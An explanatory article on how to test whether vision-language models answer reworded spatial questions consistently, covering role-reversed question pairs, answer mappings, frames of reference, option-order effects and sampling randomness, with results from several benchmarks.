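# Testing whether AI models answer reworded spatial questions consistently

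## What the test checks

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A common way to test its spatial understanding is to show it a picture, ask where one object is relative to another, and mark the answer right or wrong. A consistency test also involves asking about the same fact in different words and checking whether the answers fit together.

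Take a photograph of a table with a mug on the left and a box on the right, and four questions about it:

1. Is the mug to the left or right of the box?
2. Is the box to the left or right of the mug?
3. Which object is on the left, the mug or the box?
4. Which object is on the right, the mug or the box?

The correct answers are left, right, mug and box, and all four follow from the mug being to the left of the box in the picture. Suppose a model answers "left" to both of the first two questions. The first answer is correct, but together the two answers put the mug to the left of the box and the box to the left of the mug, which is impossible. A tester who asked only the first question would mark the model correct and miss the contradiction.

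### The parts of a spatial question

All four are forced-choice questions, which name the possible answers and make the model pick one. Some tests put the options in the sentence, while others list them underneath with letters. Forced choice makes marking easy, because a program only has to compare one word or letter with the right one. But with two options, as here, a model can score about half without looking at the picture.

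*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) splits such a question into two tasks. The model has to recover where the two objects are and track which one it is being asked to locate. The paper calls that object the target, and its position is given relative to the other object, the reference. In the first question, the mug is the target and the box is the reference. The second question swaps these roles but uses the same picture, so the correct answer changes from "left" to "right". *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), a study of how VLMs represent space internally, builds its left/right and above/below question pairs by swapping the roles in the same way.

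"Left" also depends on the viewpoint, or frame of reference. If a person in a photograph faces the camera and a ball lies near the left edge of the picture, the ball is on the viewer's left and on the person's right. Both answers are correct if the question doesn't specify the frame. *SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of spatial questions for VLMs, includes questions about which way a person's head turned between two photographs, from the viewer's perspective and from the person's own. For objects such as boxes, which have no face or front to provide a second viewpoint, the benchmark defines every relation from the camera's position.

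### Accuracy, consistency and repeatability

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Consistency is whether its answers to differently worded questions about one scene could all be true together. Repeatability is whether it gives the same answer when asked the same question, with the same wording and picture, more than once. Four imaginary models, all asked about the scene with the mug on the left, show that a model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

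| Model | Is the mug left or right of the box? | The same question again | Is the box left or right of the mug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | left | right |
| B | left | left | left |
| C | right | right | left |
| D | left | right | right |

Model A is repeatable, consistent and correct. Model B, the example from the opening, is repeatable and answers correctly when asked about the mug, but it contradicts itself when the mug and the box swap roles in the question. Model C reverses the scene, so all its answers are wrong, but it counts as consistent because they describe one possible arrangement of a mug and a box. Model D gives two different answers to the same question, so there is no stable answer to compare with its third.

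Model D's problem can come from the way VLMs generate text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one. If it always picks the most probable piece, the model gives the same answer to the same question nearly every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, answers can vary. For example, if "left" has a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, two runs of the identical question agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so they disagree 42% of the time without any rewording. A tester who overlooks this will mistake random variation for an effect of the wording. Turning off the randomness solves that problem, but a model that then repeats its answers perfectly may still answer reworded questions inconsistently, as Model B shows.

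### How a good score can hide contradictions

Accuracy does not measure whether a model's answers to paired questions agree. For example, a model might be asked two questions about each of 100 scenes, the second reversing the roles in the first, and get 180 of the 200 right, for an accuracy of 90%. If the 20 mistakes fall in ten scenes, two to a scene, the model never contradicts itself but has those ten scenes backwards. If they fall in 20 different scenes, the model contradicts itself in all 20.

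Song and colleagues tested models with role-reversed pairs of questions on What'sUp, a set of photographs in which the same objects appear in different positions. They counted a pair as consistent only if the model got both questions right. A VLM named LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.85% of the original questions correctly, but got both questions right in only 81.03% of pairs. In nearly 8% of pairs, then, it answered the original question correctly but got it wrong when the two objects swapped places in the sentence. The most extreme results came from two text-only language models that are components of two of the VLMs. These models received a written description of the scene instead of an image, and they almost always answered "left" or "above". Because the reversal always flips the correct answer, a model that gives the same answer to both questions must get one wrong. Both models scored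 50% on accuracy and 0% on consistency.

A model with a fixed-answer habit gives the same word or option letter whatever the question. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) describes a model that correctly picks option B, "right", but picks B again when the options are swapped and B means "left". In another of the paper's examples, adding the word "NOT" to a question about which hand a woman uses doesn't change the model's answer.

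Such failures are not universal. Five of the ten VLMs that Song and colleagues tested made no mistakes on images of simple coloured shapes, either on single questions or on pairs. Asking each question in two wordings is still useful, because a handful of single answers could not have distinguished those five from a model with scattered contradictions.

### Where the idea came from

The method is older than today's VLMs. It developed in visual question answering, the research task of answering free-form questions about images. Early versions differed in what they changed and in what counted as consistent.

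*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) has 22 million questions about some 113,000 images. Hudson and Manning generated the questions from scene graphs, which list the objects in each image with their properties and relations. Each question comes with a small program representing its meaning, which let them compute its entailed questions, the other questions that its answer settles. If there is a red apple to the left of the white plate, then the plate is to the right of the apple, there is a red fruit to the left of the plate, and the white thing to the right of the apple is a plate. To score consistency, they took each question a model answered correctly, measured the model's accuracy on the entailed questions, and averaged the results. People scored 98.4%. The best model of the time scored 81.59%, with an overall accuracy of 54.06%.

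Those numbers need some care because a baseline that received only the questions, without images, still scored 68.68% on consistency, with an accuracy of 41.07%. A model can therefore achieve a fair amount of this kind of consistency without seeing the image. Part of the reason may be the yes/no format. "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" and "Is the plate to the right of the apple?" both have the answer "yes", so a model that says "yes" to everything passes that pair. It fails the mug-and-box pair, where the correct answer has to change.

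*Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) started from questions that people had written. A program took each question with its correct answer and generated yes/no questions whose answers follow from it. Each new question restated the original, asked about a necessary condition, or asked about a rival answer that the correct one rules out. In a spatial example from the appendix, "Where is the fork?", answered "left of plate", becomes "Is the fork on the left of the plate?" The fork stays the target, and only the form of the question changes. In a counting example, a model correctly answered that a picture showed one bird. It then answered no when asked whether there was one bird, yes when asked whether there were two, and no when asked whether there were any.

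The test depends on the second answer following from the first. To check this, crowd workers read the original question and answer without seeing the picture, then tried to answer the implied question. They answered 99% of the time, and 97% of those answers were correct. They answered unrelated control questions about the same picture only 13% of the time.

The scoring was similar to GQA's, measuring how often a model that got a question right also got the implied ones right. The three visual models averaged between 72.5% and 75.0%, and the least accurate of them, with 61.5% accuracy, was slightly more consistent than one with 64.5% accuracy. Models got 87% to 92% of the necessary conditions right, but only 42% to 50% of the rival answers. In the printed examples, the necessary conditions have the answer "yes" and the rivals "no", so a tendency to answer "yes" would produce much the same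 pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the counting errors also arose because numbers were common among the answers in the training data but very rare in the questions.

In *SPARTQA*, Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2021) tested models on text alone. The models read short stories about coloured shapes in blocks and answered questions about the layout, so a contradiction could not come from misreading an image. The paper also distinguished consistency sets from contrast sets, which earlier tests had tended to conflate. A consistency set asks for the same information in another form. For example, a model that has answered that the blue circle is left of the big shape may be asked how the big shape relates to the blue circle, which it can work out from its first answer. A contrast set makes a small change that alters the answer, such as replacing "Is the blue circle below the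 black triangle?" with "Is the blue circle below all triangles?" The model has to go back to the story to answer the new question, so it can get it wrong without contradicting anything it has said.

The consistency and contrast sets both counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly. On questions asking for the relation between two objects, the language model XLNet got 88.56% of the consistency questions right and 50% of the contrast questions, so it could usually reverse a relation but often missed a change in meaning. On questions asking which of two objects fits a description, BERT, an older language model, had an accuracy of 71.44%. Among the questions it had answered correctly, it got only 16.99% of the consistency rewordings right.

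The last forerunner, *CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022), argued that earlier checks often mixed several skills and changed the kind of answer from one question to the next. It therefore used more than 190,000 pairs of questions, with one difference within each pair, divided into six tests. In four tests the answer should stay the same. These rephrase the question, reorder a list of options or objects, use a broader or narrower word for an object ("jacket" and "clothes"), or blur or remove irrelevant parts of the image. In the other two the answer should change, because one adds a negation and the other replaces an adjective with its opposite.

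They also changed what counts as consistent. Their self-consistency score counts a pair as consistent if the two answers match where they should match and differ where they should differ, even when both are wrong. A separate score, comprehensive accuracy, requires both answers to be correct. LXMERT, the strongest of the six models overall, was self-consistent on 83.8% of the rephrased pairs but got both answers right on only 61.9%. On about 22% of pairs, it gave the same wrong answer twice, as Model C would. By contrast, on negated pairs such as "Are there any apples in this picture?" and "Are there no apples in this picture?", the models were self-consistent only 18% to 28% of the time, with an accuracy of around 50%. A model that overlooks the word "no" would score this way, because it would give both questions the same answer and be right on one of them.

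None of the six tests swapped the target and the reference of a spatial relation, which is the difference between the first mug question and the second. SpinBench does swap them, and Zhang and colleagues divide its rewordings into two kinds. A symmetric rewording replaces the relation with its opposite or swaps the two objects, so the correct answer changes in a known way. A syntactic rewording asks for the same fact in another form, as when "Which object is on the left?" becomes "Is the mug on the left or right of the box?"

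## Rewordings that keep the answer and rewordings that reverse it

Whether a rewording changes the correct answer depends on both the edit and the form of the question. Swapping the mug and the box turns "yes" into "no" in one kind of question and makes no difference in another, so a tester who gets this wrong will mark correct answers as contradictions. Testers have few earlier examples to follow. Of the eight spatial benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues compare with SpinBench, only one has symmetric rewordings and none has syntactic ones.

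The earlier questions about the mug on the left and the box on the right offered a choice either between relations ("Is the mug to the left or right of the box?") or between objects ("Which object is on the left, the mug or the box?"). A third common form is the yes/no question "Is the mug to the left of the box?", and its answer is "yes".

### The edits one at a time

The simplest edit replaces the relation word with its opposite. If the mug is to the left of the box, changing "left" to "right" in "Is the mug to the left of the box?" changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The same edit to "Which object is on the left, the mug or the box?" changes the answer from "mug" to "box". The relation-choice question already contains both words, so swapping them only changes the order of the options, and "Is the mug to the right or left of the box?" still has the answer "left".

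Another edit swaps the objects in the question. With the mug on the left, the answer to "Is the box to the left of the mug?" is "no", and the answer to "Is the box to the left or right of the mug?" is "right", so both answers reverse. This time only the object-choice question keeps its answer, "the mug", because changing "the mug or the box" to "the box or the mug" only reorders its options.

A tester can also swap both the objects and the direction. The yes/no question becomes "Is the box to the right of the mug?", and the answer is still "yes". This is because "right of" is the converse of "left of", meaning the relation that holds when the two objects trade places in the sentence. Of the three forms, only the yes/no question keeps its answer after both swaps. In the other two, one swap only reorders the options, and the other reverses the answer.

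The table gives the correct answers for each form, with the mug on the left throughout.

| Edit | Yes/no | Choice of relation | Choice of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | left | mug |
| Swap the relation words | no (reversed) | left (same) | box (reversed) |
| Swap the objects | no (reversed) | right (reversed) | mug (same) |
| Swap both | yes (same) | right (reversed) | box (reversed) |
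| Negate | no (reversed) | no natural version | box (reversed) |
| Paraphrase | yes (same) | left (same) | mug (same) |

The answer to a negated yes/no question can be ambiguous. If someone asks "Is the mug not to the left of the box?", "no" could mean "no, it isn't" or "no, you're wrong, it is". "Is it false that the mug is to the left of the box?" is clumsy but clear. Asking whether a statement is true or false is clearer still. If the mug is on the left, the statement "The mug is not to the left of the box" is false. The object-choice question is easier to negate, as in "Which object is not on the left?"

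A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a question and therefore its answer. For example, "Is the mug to the left of the box?" can become "Does the mug stand to the left of the box?" But removing a few words can change the meaning. "Is the mug on the left?" doesn't mention the box, so a reader could take it to be about the left half of the picture. If both objects are in the right half, with the mug nearer the middle, the answer to the original question is yes, but the answer to the shortened one, read this way, is no.

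Changing the form of the question means moving to another column of the table. The answer then comes from a different set of words, so the tester has to translate it. If the answer in the object-choice form is "mug", the answer in the relation-choice form is "left" when the question is about the mug and "right" when it is about the box. SpinBench has a set of this kind for depth, with a mug and a Rubik's cube. The questions are which object is in the back, whether the mug is in front of or behind the cube, and whether the cube is in front of or behind the mug. If the cube is in the back, the answers are "Rubik's cube", "in front of" and "behind".

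The correct option letter can change when the answer doesn't. If "A. mug, B. box" becomes "A. box, B. mug", the correct word is still "mug", but the correct letter changes from A to B. The letter can also stay the same when the answer changes. If the tester replaces "left" with "right" in the object-choice question and also reorders the options, the correct word changes from "mug" to "box" but the correct letter is still A, so a model that always picks A would get both questions right.

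### A rule for any change

Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, give a general rule that covers changes to the picture as well as to the question. Call the change T. Let y be the correct answer before the change and y′ the correct answer after it. The change is usable for a consistency test if

y′ = φ_T(y),

where φ_T (phi) is a mapping that the tester knows from the change alone. For a paraphrase, φ_T leaves every answer as it is. For an object swap in a yes/no question, φ_T turns "yes" into "no" and "no" into "yes". Cropping a photograph without losing either object keeps the answer to a left/right question, while mirroring the photograph reverses it. So does physically exchanging the mug and the box and leaving the question alone, which is one of the two changes that Song and colleagues use.

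The mapping lets a tester check consistency without knowing the correct answer y. If a and a′ are the model's answers to the two questions, they are consistent when a′ = φ_T(a). For instance, swapping the objects in a yes/no question should reverse the answer, so the pair passes if the model answers "yes" then "no" or "no" then "yes", whichever side the mug is on. If a pair with only two possible answers fails, exactly one of the answers is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Any pair that passes has either two right answers or two wrong ones. Because the check needs no labelled data, Uscidda and colleagues also use it as a reward for training models.

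One rewording can combine several changes. For a yes/no question, an even number of reversals keeps the answer and an odd number reverses it, because every two reversals cancel out. With "yes" written as 1, "no" as 0 and n for the number of reversals, φ_T(y) is the remainder when y + n is divided by 2.

An example from Uscidda and colleagues has three reversals. With the mug and the box, it goes like this:

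1. The original question is "Is the mug to the left of the box?" The answer is yes.
2. The tester mirrors the photograph, which puts the mug on the right. The answer to the same question is now no.
3. The tester swaps the objects in the question: "Is the box to the left of the mug?" In the mirrored photograph, the answer is yes.
4. The tester replaces "left" with "right": "Is the box to the right of the mug?" The answer is no.

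Three reversals have changed the correct answer from "yes" to "no". The model receives only the first and last versions, and its two answers have to differ. They would still have to differ if the box had been on the left to begin with, because the correct answers would then have been no, yes, no and yes.

The same counting produces a full variant set, which is all the rewordings of one question about one scene. A statement about the mug and the box can use "left" or "right", name either object first, and include "not" or leave it out. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 statements. With the mug on the left, four are true:

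- The mug is to the left of the box.
- The box is to the right of the mug.
- The mug is not to the right of the box.
- The box is not to the left of the mug.

The other four each differ from one of these by a single reversal, so they are false.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the tester has to follow each answer through the changes rather than just count reversals. Suppose the options are left, right, in front and behind. Swapping the objects exchanges left with right and in front with behind. Mirroring the photograph exchanges only left with right. If the tester makes both changes, "left" becomes "right" and then "left" again, while "in front" becomes "behind".

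### When opposites leave a gap

All of this assumes that a mapping exists, meaning that the correct answer to the second question follows from the correct answer to the first without further information about the scene. This is often not true of questions that use spatial words.

Suppose the mug is directly behind the box, so that from the camera it is neither to the left nor to the right. The questions "Is the mug to the left of the box?", "Is the mug to the right of the box?" and "Is the box to the left of the mug?" then all have the answer "no". Under the counting rule, the second and third answers should each be the opposite of the first, so a checker that uses the rule would mark a model wrong for three correct answers.

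Replacing "left" with "right" doesn't always reverse the answer, because a mug that isn't to the left of a box may be aligned with it rather than to its right. Two "yes" answers therefore always contradict each other, but two "no" answers do so only when the scene rules out alignment. The double swap keeps the answer the same in any scene, since "The mug is to the left of the box" and "The box is to the right of the mug" are either both true or both false, even when the objects are aligned. Adding "not" to a statement always reverses its truth value.

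How often "not left" means "right" depends on where a tester draws the boundary of "left". In *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) move one object around another in steps of 10 degrees, which gives 36 images. They count a relation as holding anywhere in the half-circle centred on its direction, so the left and right regions cover the whole circle and meet only directly in front and directly behind. "Not left" therefore means "right" in the other 34 images. One of their measures, spatial opposite consistency, relies on this. It compares the probability that a model accepts "left" with the probability that it rejects "right", and the two should be equal. This seems too strict at the two meeting points, where a model that firmly rejects both words would score badly even though many people would also reject both.

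The half-circles for "left" and "in front" also overlap. An object at 45 degrees, in front and to the left, falls in both, so both questions can have the answer "yes". Replacing "left" with "in front" is not a reversal, because knowing one answer doesn't determine the other. Only words from opposite ends of the same axis, such as "left" and "right", can serve as a reversal.

"Next to" and "touching" are their own converses. If the mug is next to the box, the box is next to the mug, so swapping the objects keeps the answer. A program that counts every object swap as a reversal will get all such questions wrong. "Under" is slightly too weak to be the converse of "on". If the mug is on the box, the box is under the mug, but a box can also be under a mug with a shelf between them.

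### When the viewpoint decides

"In front of" raises a different difficulty because some objects have no front or back. Suppose a ball lies a metre from a car's headlights. The ball is in front of the car, judged by the car's own front. Swapping the objects and the relation gives "The car is behind the ball", which is meaningless when judged by the ball's own front, because it has none. A listener has to use another viewpoint, such as the camera's, and from there the car may be to the left of the ball.

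The linguist Stephen Levinson has worked out which frames of reference allow this kind of inference. Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, finds three frames in the world's languages:

- An intrinsic description locates the target from a part of the reference object, as in "at the chair's front". It involves two things, the target and the reference.
- A relative description adds a viewpoint. "The ball is to the left of the tree" is true for someone standing in a particular place, so it involves three things.
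- An absolute description uses fixed directions such as north. Like an intrinsic one, it involves only the target and the reference.

Absolute descriptions always support converse inference. If the spoon is north of the cup, the cup is south of the spoon. Relative descriptions support it as long as the viewpoint stays the same. Intrinsic descriptions don't support it, because the first statement depends on which way one object faces and the second depends on which way the other faces. If two people face each other, each is in front of the other, so swapping them in the question keeps the answer. If they stand in a queue, one is in front and the other is behind, so swapping them reverses it. The words of the question are the same in both scenes, so there is no single φ_T for the swap.

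Chains of three objects follow the same pattern. If a mug is to the left of a box and the box is to the left of a lamp, the mug is to the left of the lamp, provided that the viewpoint is constant. The inference can fail with intrinsic fronts. If Ben and Carl face each other and Ann stands behind Carl, then Ann is in front of Ben and Ben is in front of Carl, but Ann is not in front of Carl. A tester can therefore add such chains to a variant set for left and right as seen from the camera, but not for people's own fronts.

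Whether a change to the picture reverses the answer also depends on the frame. If the car turns to face the opposite way without moving, the ball that was in front of it is now behind it in the car's frame, but their relation from the camera's viewpoint stays the same. Moving the camera can change the description from the camera's viewpoint but not the one in the car's frame.

A question can avoid ambiguity by stating its frame of reference. In one scene from Lee and colleagues, a ball is behind a car from the camera's viewpoint, to its left from a woman's viewpoint, and to its right from the car's. They therefore begin questions with phrases such as "From the camera's viewpoint". A rewording must keep the same viewpoint, but one of their templates names the viewpoint of whichever object is the reference object. A program that swapped the ball and the car before filling in that template would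 ask for the viewpoint of the ball, which doesn't have one.

A paraphrase that looks harmless can change the frame of reference. Levinson points out that in English, "to the left of the chair" can mean left from the viewer's position, while "at the chair's left" means the chair's own left. If the chair faces the camera, these are opposite sides. Translation is even riskier, because a literal translation of a question may have a different correct answer. In Hausa, the sentence that translates word for word as "The cat is in front of the tree" means what an English speaker would express with "behind the tree". In Tamil, left and right can also reverse.

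None of these problems arises when a mug and a box are seen from the camera with a clear left-to-right gap between them, which is a good reason to start with such scenes.

### Equal in logic, unequal in difficulty

Two questions can differ in difficulty even when the answer to each determines the answer to the other. The psychologists Herbert Clark and William Chase studied this in 1972, in four experiments that timed people as they judged whether a sentence such as "Star isn't above plus" was true or false of a picture. The sentences used "above" or "below" and "is" or "isn't", and could name either symbol first, which gives eight sentences built in the same way as the eight statements about the mug and the box. Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for psychology experiments, still distributes a version of the task with the original abstract.

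Clark and Chase proposed that people turn the sentence and the picture into the same kind of simple proposition and then compare the two in a series of mental steps, each of which adds time. If the picture shows a star above a plus, "Star is above plus" matches it, and the answer is "true". "Plus is above star" doesn't match, so the answer switches to "false". In "Star isn't above plus", the negation makes the answer switch. "Plus isn't above star" has both the mismatch and the negation, so the answer switches twice and is "true". If this account is right, people do something close to counting reversals, and each reversal slows them down.

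The account predicts that people should be quicker to judge an affirmative sentence true than false, but quicker to judge a negative sentence false than true. The experiments found this pattern, and *Verifying Negative Sentences* (2021) describes it as often reported in the decades of research since. The reason is less settled. Many linguists and psychologists think negation takes extra effort because context is missing. People usually say "The mug isn't to the left of the box" when someone has suggested that it is, but in the laboratory no one has suggested it.

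Rewordings without negation can also differ in difficulty. Clark and Chase found that people processed "above" faster than "below", although "Star is above plus" and "Plus is below star" are true of exactly the same pictures. So even the double swap, logically the safest rewording, can make a question harder.

Clark (1972), in *Answering the question 'Where is it?'*, proposed that a question is easy when its underlying form matches that of the statement that answers it, and difficult otherwise. In one of his examples, the listener is told that a blue block is on top of a red one and asked where the red block is. The statement locates the blue block, so the listener has to swap target and reference, as in the mug-and-box questions. A mismatch should matter most when a model reads a description of a scene, because a description, unlike a photograph, has to make one object the target.

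How people store the sentence also depends on the task. Tversky (1975), in *Pictorial Encoding of Sentences in Sentence-Picture Comparison*, found that people kept the sentence in verbal form when the picture appeared at the same time, but turned it into a mental picture when the picture came later. The choice between "above" and "below" presumably matters less once the sentence has become a mental picture. So the extra difficulty of a wording varies with the task, and a tester can't measure it once and subtract it.

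People and VLMs find some of the same things hard, though human response times don't carry over directly to VLMs. Across SpinBench's subtasks, the models' average accuracy tended to be lower where people took longer to answer (correlation −0.54). That result compares different tasks, such as judging left and right or imagining a scene from behind, and doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Still, a model that answers "Is the mug to the left of the box?" correctly but fails on a negated version may have located both objects correctly and mishandled "not".

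## Holding everything else constant

A model's answer can change between two versions of a question for reasons other than the rewording. The objects may be almost level, the answer options may have moved, or the software may have picked a different word at random. A tester can control for each of these, but doing so usually requires more questions or narrows the result. A tester can also ask every version in a new conversation with the same image file, which has neither drawback. If an earlier answer is in the conversation, the model may repeat it.

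### Scenes with one clear answer

If the mug is only a few pixels to the left of the box, almost any change can alter the answer, and people may disagree about which answer is correct. Testers therefore set a minimum gap. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a test for robotics, keeps questions comparing two objects only if their distances differ by at least 15%, or their sizes by at least 10%, depending on which is being compared. *ReVSI* (2026), a benchmark of 3D reasoning, drops comparisons that differ by less than 0.3 metres. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) requires a difference of more than a metre because it measures distance to the centre of each object. The centre of a deep sofa might be 3 metres away and its front edge only 2.2, so a stool at 2.7 metres would be nearer than the sofa's centre but farther than its front edge. For left and right in a photograph, the equivalent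 is a clear horizontal gap between the objects' outlines.

Options can also overlap. If the answer is "front-left", then "front" and "left" are both defensible, so *From Hallucination to Grounding* doesn't offer them as wrong answers. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) spaces its horizontal directions 90 degrees apart for the same reason.

A test also needs a threshold for how much of an object must be visible. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) measures the visible share of the target and treats anything under 5% as fully hidden. When an object is partly hidden, reviewers remove the questions that can't be answered from the view. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* requires a minimum number of pixels, which in some cases is higher for the object that is the correct answer. In a consistency test, both objects should meet the higher minimum, because reversing the question can make the other object the correct answer.

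Computed positions can be wrong, so people should check the results. For *SpaceCast-Bench*, at least two annotators judged every question without seeing each other's decisions or the computed answer.

Filtering out questions may leave an easier test. In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how VLMs respond to changes in questions and images. One of their tests needed a replacement image for each question, so they dropped questions that had none. This left 385 of 1,858 questions about depth, according to the supplement. On another dataset, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6 34B rose from 77.7% to 92.5%, partly because the filter removed rare, difficult questions. A tester who also wants to know about hard scenes can keep the near-ties as a separate group and report results by the size of the gap.

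### A stated viewpoint

All versions of a question should state the viewpoint in the same words, because those words can affect the answer by themselves. If only one version included them, a tester could mistake their effect for that of the rewording. Zhang and colleagues state the viewpoint in every SpinBench question. Lee and colleagues tested models on scenes containing a car or another object with a front, and scored the answers from the camera's viewpoint. Adding "From the camera's viewpoint" to the question lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B by 15 points, to 51.6%, and that of InternLM-XComposer2 by 7 points, to 85.6%.

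All nine models in the study scored close to chance when a question specified the viewpoint of another person or object in the scene. The camera's viewpoint is therefore the better choice for testing rewordings, though the results won't show whether models are consistent from other viewpoints.

### The order of the options

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts*, gave models an image with three captions and asked which caption didn't match. When the wrong caption misstated a relation, the VLM BakLLaVA found it 41.26% of the time if it came first, 37.45% if second and 75.96% if last. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less, from 78.52% to 84.13% on its best prompt.

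A tester can keep the options in one order throughout a variant set or randomise them. Suppose a model always picks A. If the options are always "A. left, B. right", it answers "left" about both the mug and the box, so it contradicts itself on every object swap and the habit is easy to see. Randomising the order for each question stops the habit from favouring one answer overall, but the model is then consistent on about half the pairs, so the habit looks like random guessing.

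Fixing the order has a drawback as well. On a paraphrase, where the correct letter stays the same, a model that always picks A looks perfectly consistent. A fixed order also can't separate a habit of choosing A from a habit of saying "left". Asking each question in both orders can, as this table shows for a mug on the left:

| Question | Options | Correct | Always picks A | Always says "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
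| Is the mug left or right of the box? | A. left, B. right | left | left | left |
| Is the mug left or right of the box? | A. right, B. left | left | right | left |
| Is the box left or right of the mug? | A. left, B. right | right | left | left |
| Is the box left or right of the mug? | A. right, B. left | right | right | left |

The two habits give the same answers in the first and third rows, and a fixed order would include only those rows. Using both orders doubles the number of questions. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option in every position once.

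This needs to be done for every wording, because a rewording can change which position a model favours. When Dumpala and colleagues asked "Do any of these captions fail to correspond with the image?", BakLLaVA did best on relations when the wrong caption came first (67.42%) and worst when it came last (49.30%), the reverse of the earlier pattern.

In *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage pour la tâche de question-réponse*, Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh (2025) compared reordering the answer options with rewording the question, using every option order and five rephrasings of each question. The questions came from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, many without images, so the results bear only indirectly on spatial tests. On two-option questions, the closest to a choice between left and right, LLaVA's answers matched its original answer 95.37% of the time across option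 orders and 85.18% across rephrasings. The 95.37% may overstate consistency, because the score seems to count the original order as one of the two. If so, half the comparisons would match automatically, and reordering would really have changed about 9% of answers, still fewer than the roughly 15% changed by rewording.

The wrong options should stay the same too. *DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2025), a multiple-choice benchmark for VLMs, has three sets of four options for each question about the positions of objects. The wrong options vary between sets, and sometimes the correct one does too, for example by giving the position relative to a different object. Gemini Flash answered 78.1% of questions correctly with one set, but only 53.2% correctly with all three. GPT-4 fell from 48.4% to 26.0%. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right three times. If Gemini Flash's errors had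 been independent, it would have got all three right 0.781³ = 48% of the time. Its actual score was not far above that, so its errors were spread across the option sets more than they were concentrated on particular pictures.

### Asking the identical question again

Random sampling alone can change a fair number of answers. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) cites a study of language models that found up to 10% variation across repeated runs of identical inputs. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) found that randomness within a model explained 33.70% of the variance in fluency, a standard measure of how many ideas someone produces, while differences between prompts explained 4.22%. Creative tasks leave far more room for variation than a choice between left and right, so these shares of variance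 don't carry over directly to spatial questions.

The best control is to ask each version several times without changing anything. Let p be the probability that the model places the mug on the left when asked with one wording, and q the probability when asked with another, after translating the answers. The chances of disagreement are then:

- two runs of the first wording: 2p(1 − p)
- two runs of the second wording: 2q(1 − q)
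- one run of each: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)², which is the disagreement due to the rewording. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the two wordings disagree 42% of the time and repeated questions disagree 33% of the time on average, so the rewording adds only 9 percentage points. The difference p − q is also worth reporting, because squaring it makes a small shift look negligible.

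With 100 scenes, eight wordings and two option orders, running each question five times produces 8,000 answers instead of 1,600. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate for one scene (if p is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14), so the comparison should average over many scenes.

Turning off the randomness takes fewer runs, and Quan and colleagues did this for LLaVA, but it hides how close the model was to giving the other answer. A rewording that lowers the probability of "left" from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the answer, while a much larger drop from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't. Some services also return different answers with the randomness turned off, so a tester should still repeat a sample of the questions.

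### Reading the answers correctly

A program that extracts answers from a model's replies can create false contradictions. Suppose a model replies, "The box is to the right of the mug, so the mug is on the left." A program that takes the first direction word will record "right". If the model answers another wording of the question with just "left", the two answers appear to conflict.

Asking for a single letter reduces the problem. Sterz and colleagues also used a pattern-matching rule to accept variants such as "B." and "B:". When they checked 50 answers that the program had marked wrong, three were right. That is 6%, but the sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. In a consistency test, it makes sense to check the pairs that disagree and to count unreadable answers separately for each wording.

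Another method is to take the permitted letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. This removes the need to interpret a reply, but those probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. Requiring a strict format can cause worse problems, because a model can score low from trouble with the format rather than with the scene. On DARE's questions about position, Idefics2 scored 59.1% when it could reply with a letter and 0% when it had to use JSON, a structured data format. GPT-4 scored about 52% either way.

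### The instructions around the question

Everything outside the reworded sentence should stay the same, including the introduction, the position of the image and the instructions for answering. Sterz and colleagues tried three sets of instructions, one of which told the model to imagine being a student. On questions about position, Gemini Flash's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points across the three sets, compared with 2 for GPT-4.

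The permitted answers also affect the results. When GPT-4o could answer "none" in the caption test, it found the wrong relation 58.69% to 71.19% of the time, depending on the order of the captions. Without that option, it did so 78.52% to 84.13% of the time. Adding "neither" to only one version of a mug-and-box question could have a similar effect.

Using the same instructions for every question makes the comparison fair, but the result may apply only to those instructions. Repeating the whole test with a second or third set would show whether the result changes, though this also requires more questions.

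### Checking paraphrases written by a model

Language models can easily produce thousands of paraphrases, but some of them ask a different question. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific analysis, checked 50 paraphrases from each of three models by hand. The share that kept the meaning was 96% for GPT-OSS 20B, 78% for Qwen3 4B and 62% for Gemma 3 27B. At least 94% of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so fluency is a poor guide to whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning. With Qwen3's paraphrases, a model that answered every question correctly could still appear inconsistent on up to 22% of the pairs of original and paraphrase.

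The type of edit also matters. *Say It Another Way* (2025) checked paraphrases by ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Both models did well at changing prepositions, but when they had to switch between active and passive voice, only about 33% of ChatGPT's attempts and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid. Most of the errors were failures to follow the instruction. Changing a preposition is still risky in a spatial question, because "on", "over" and "above" describe different scenes.

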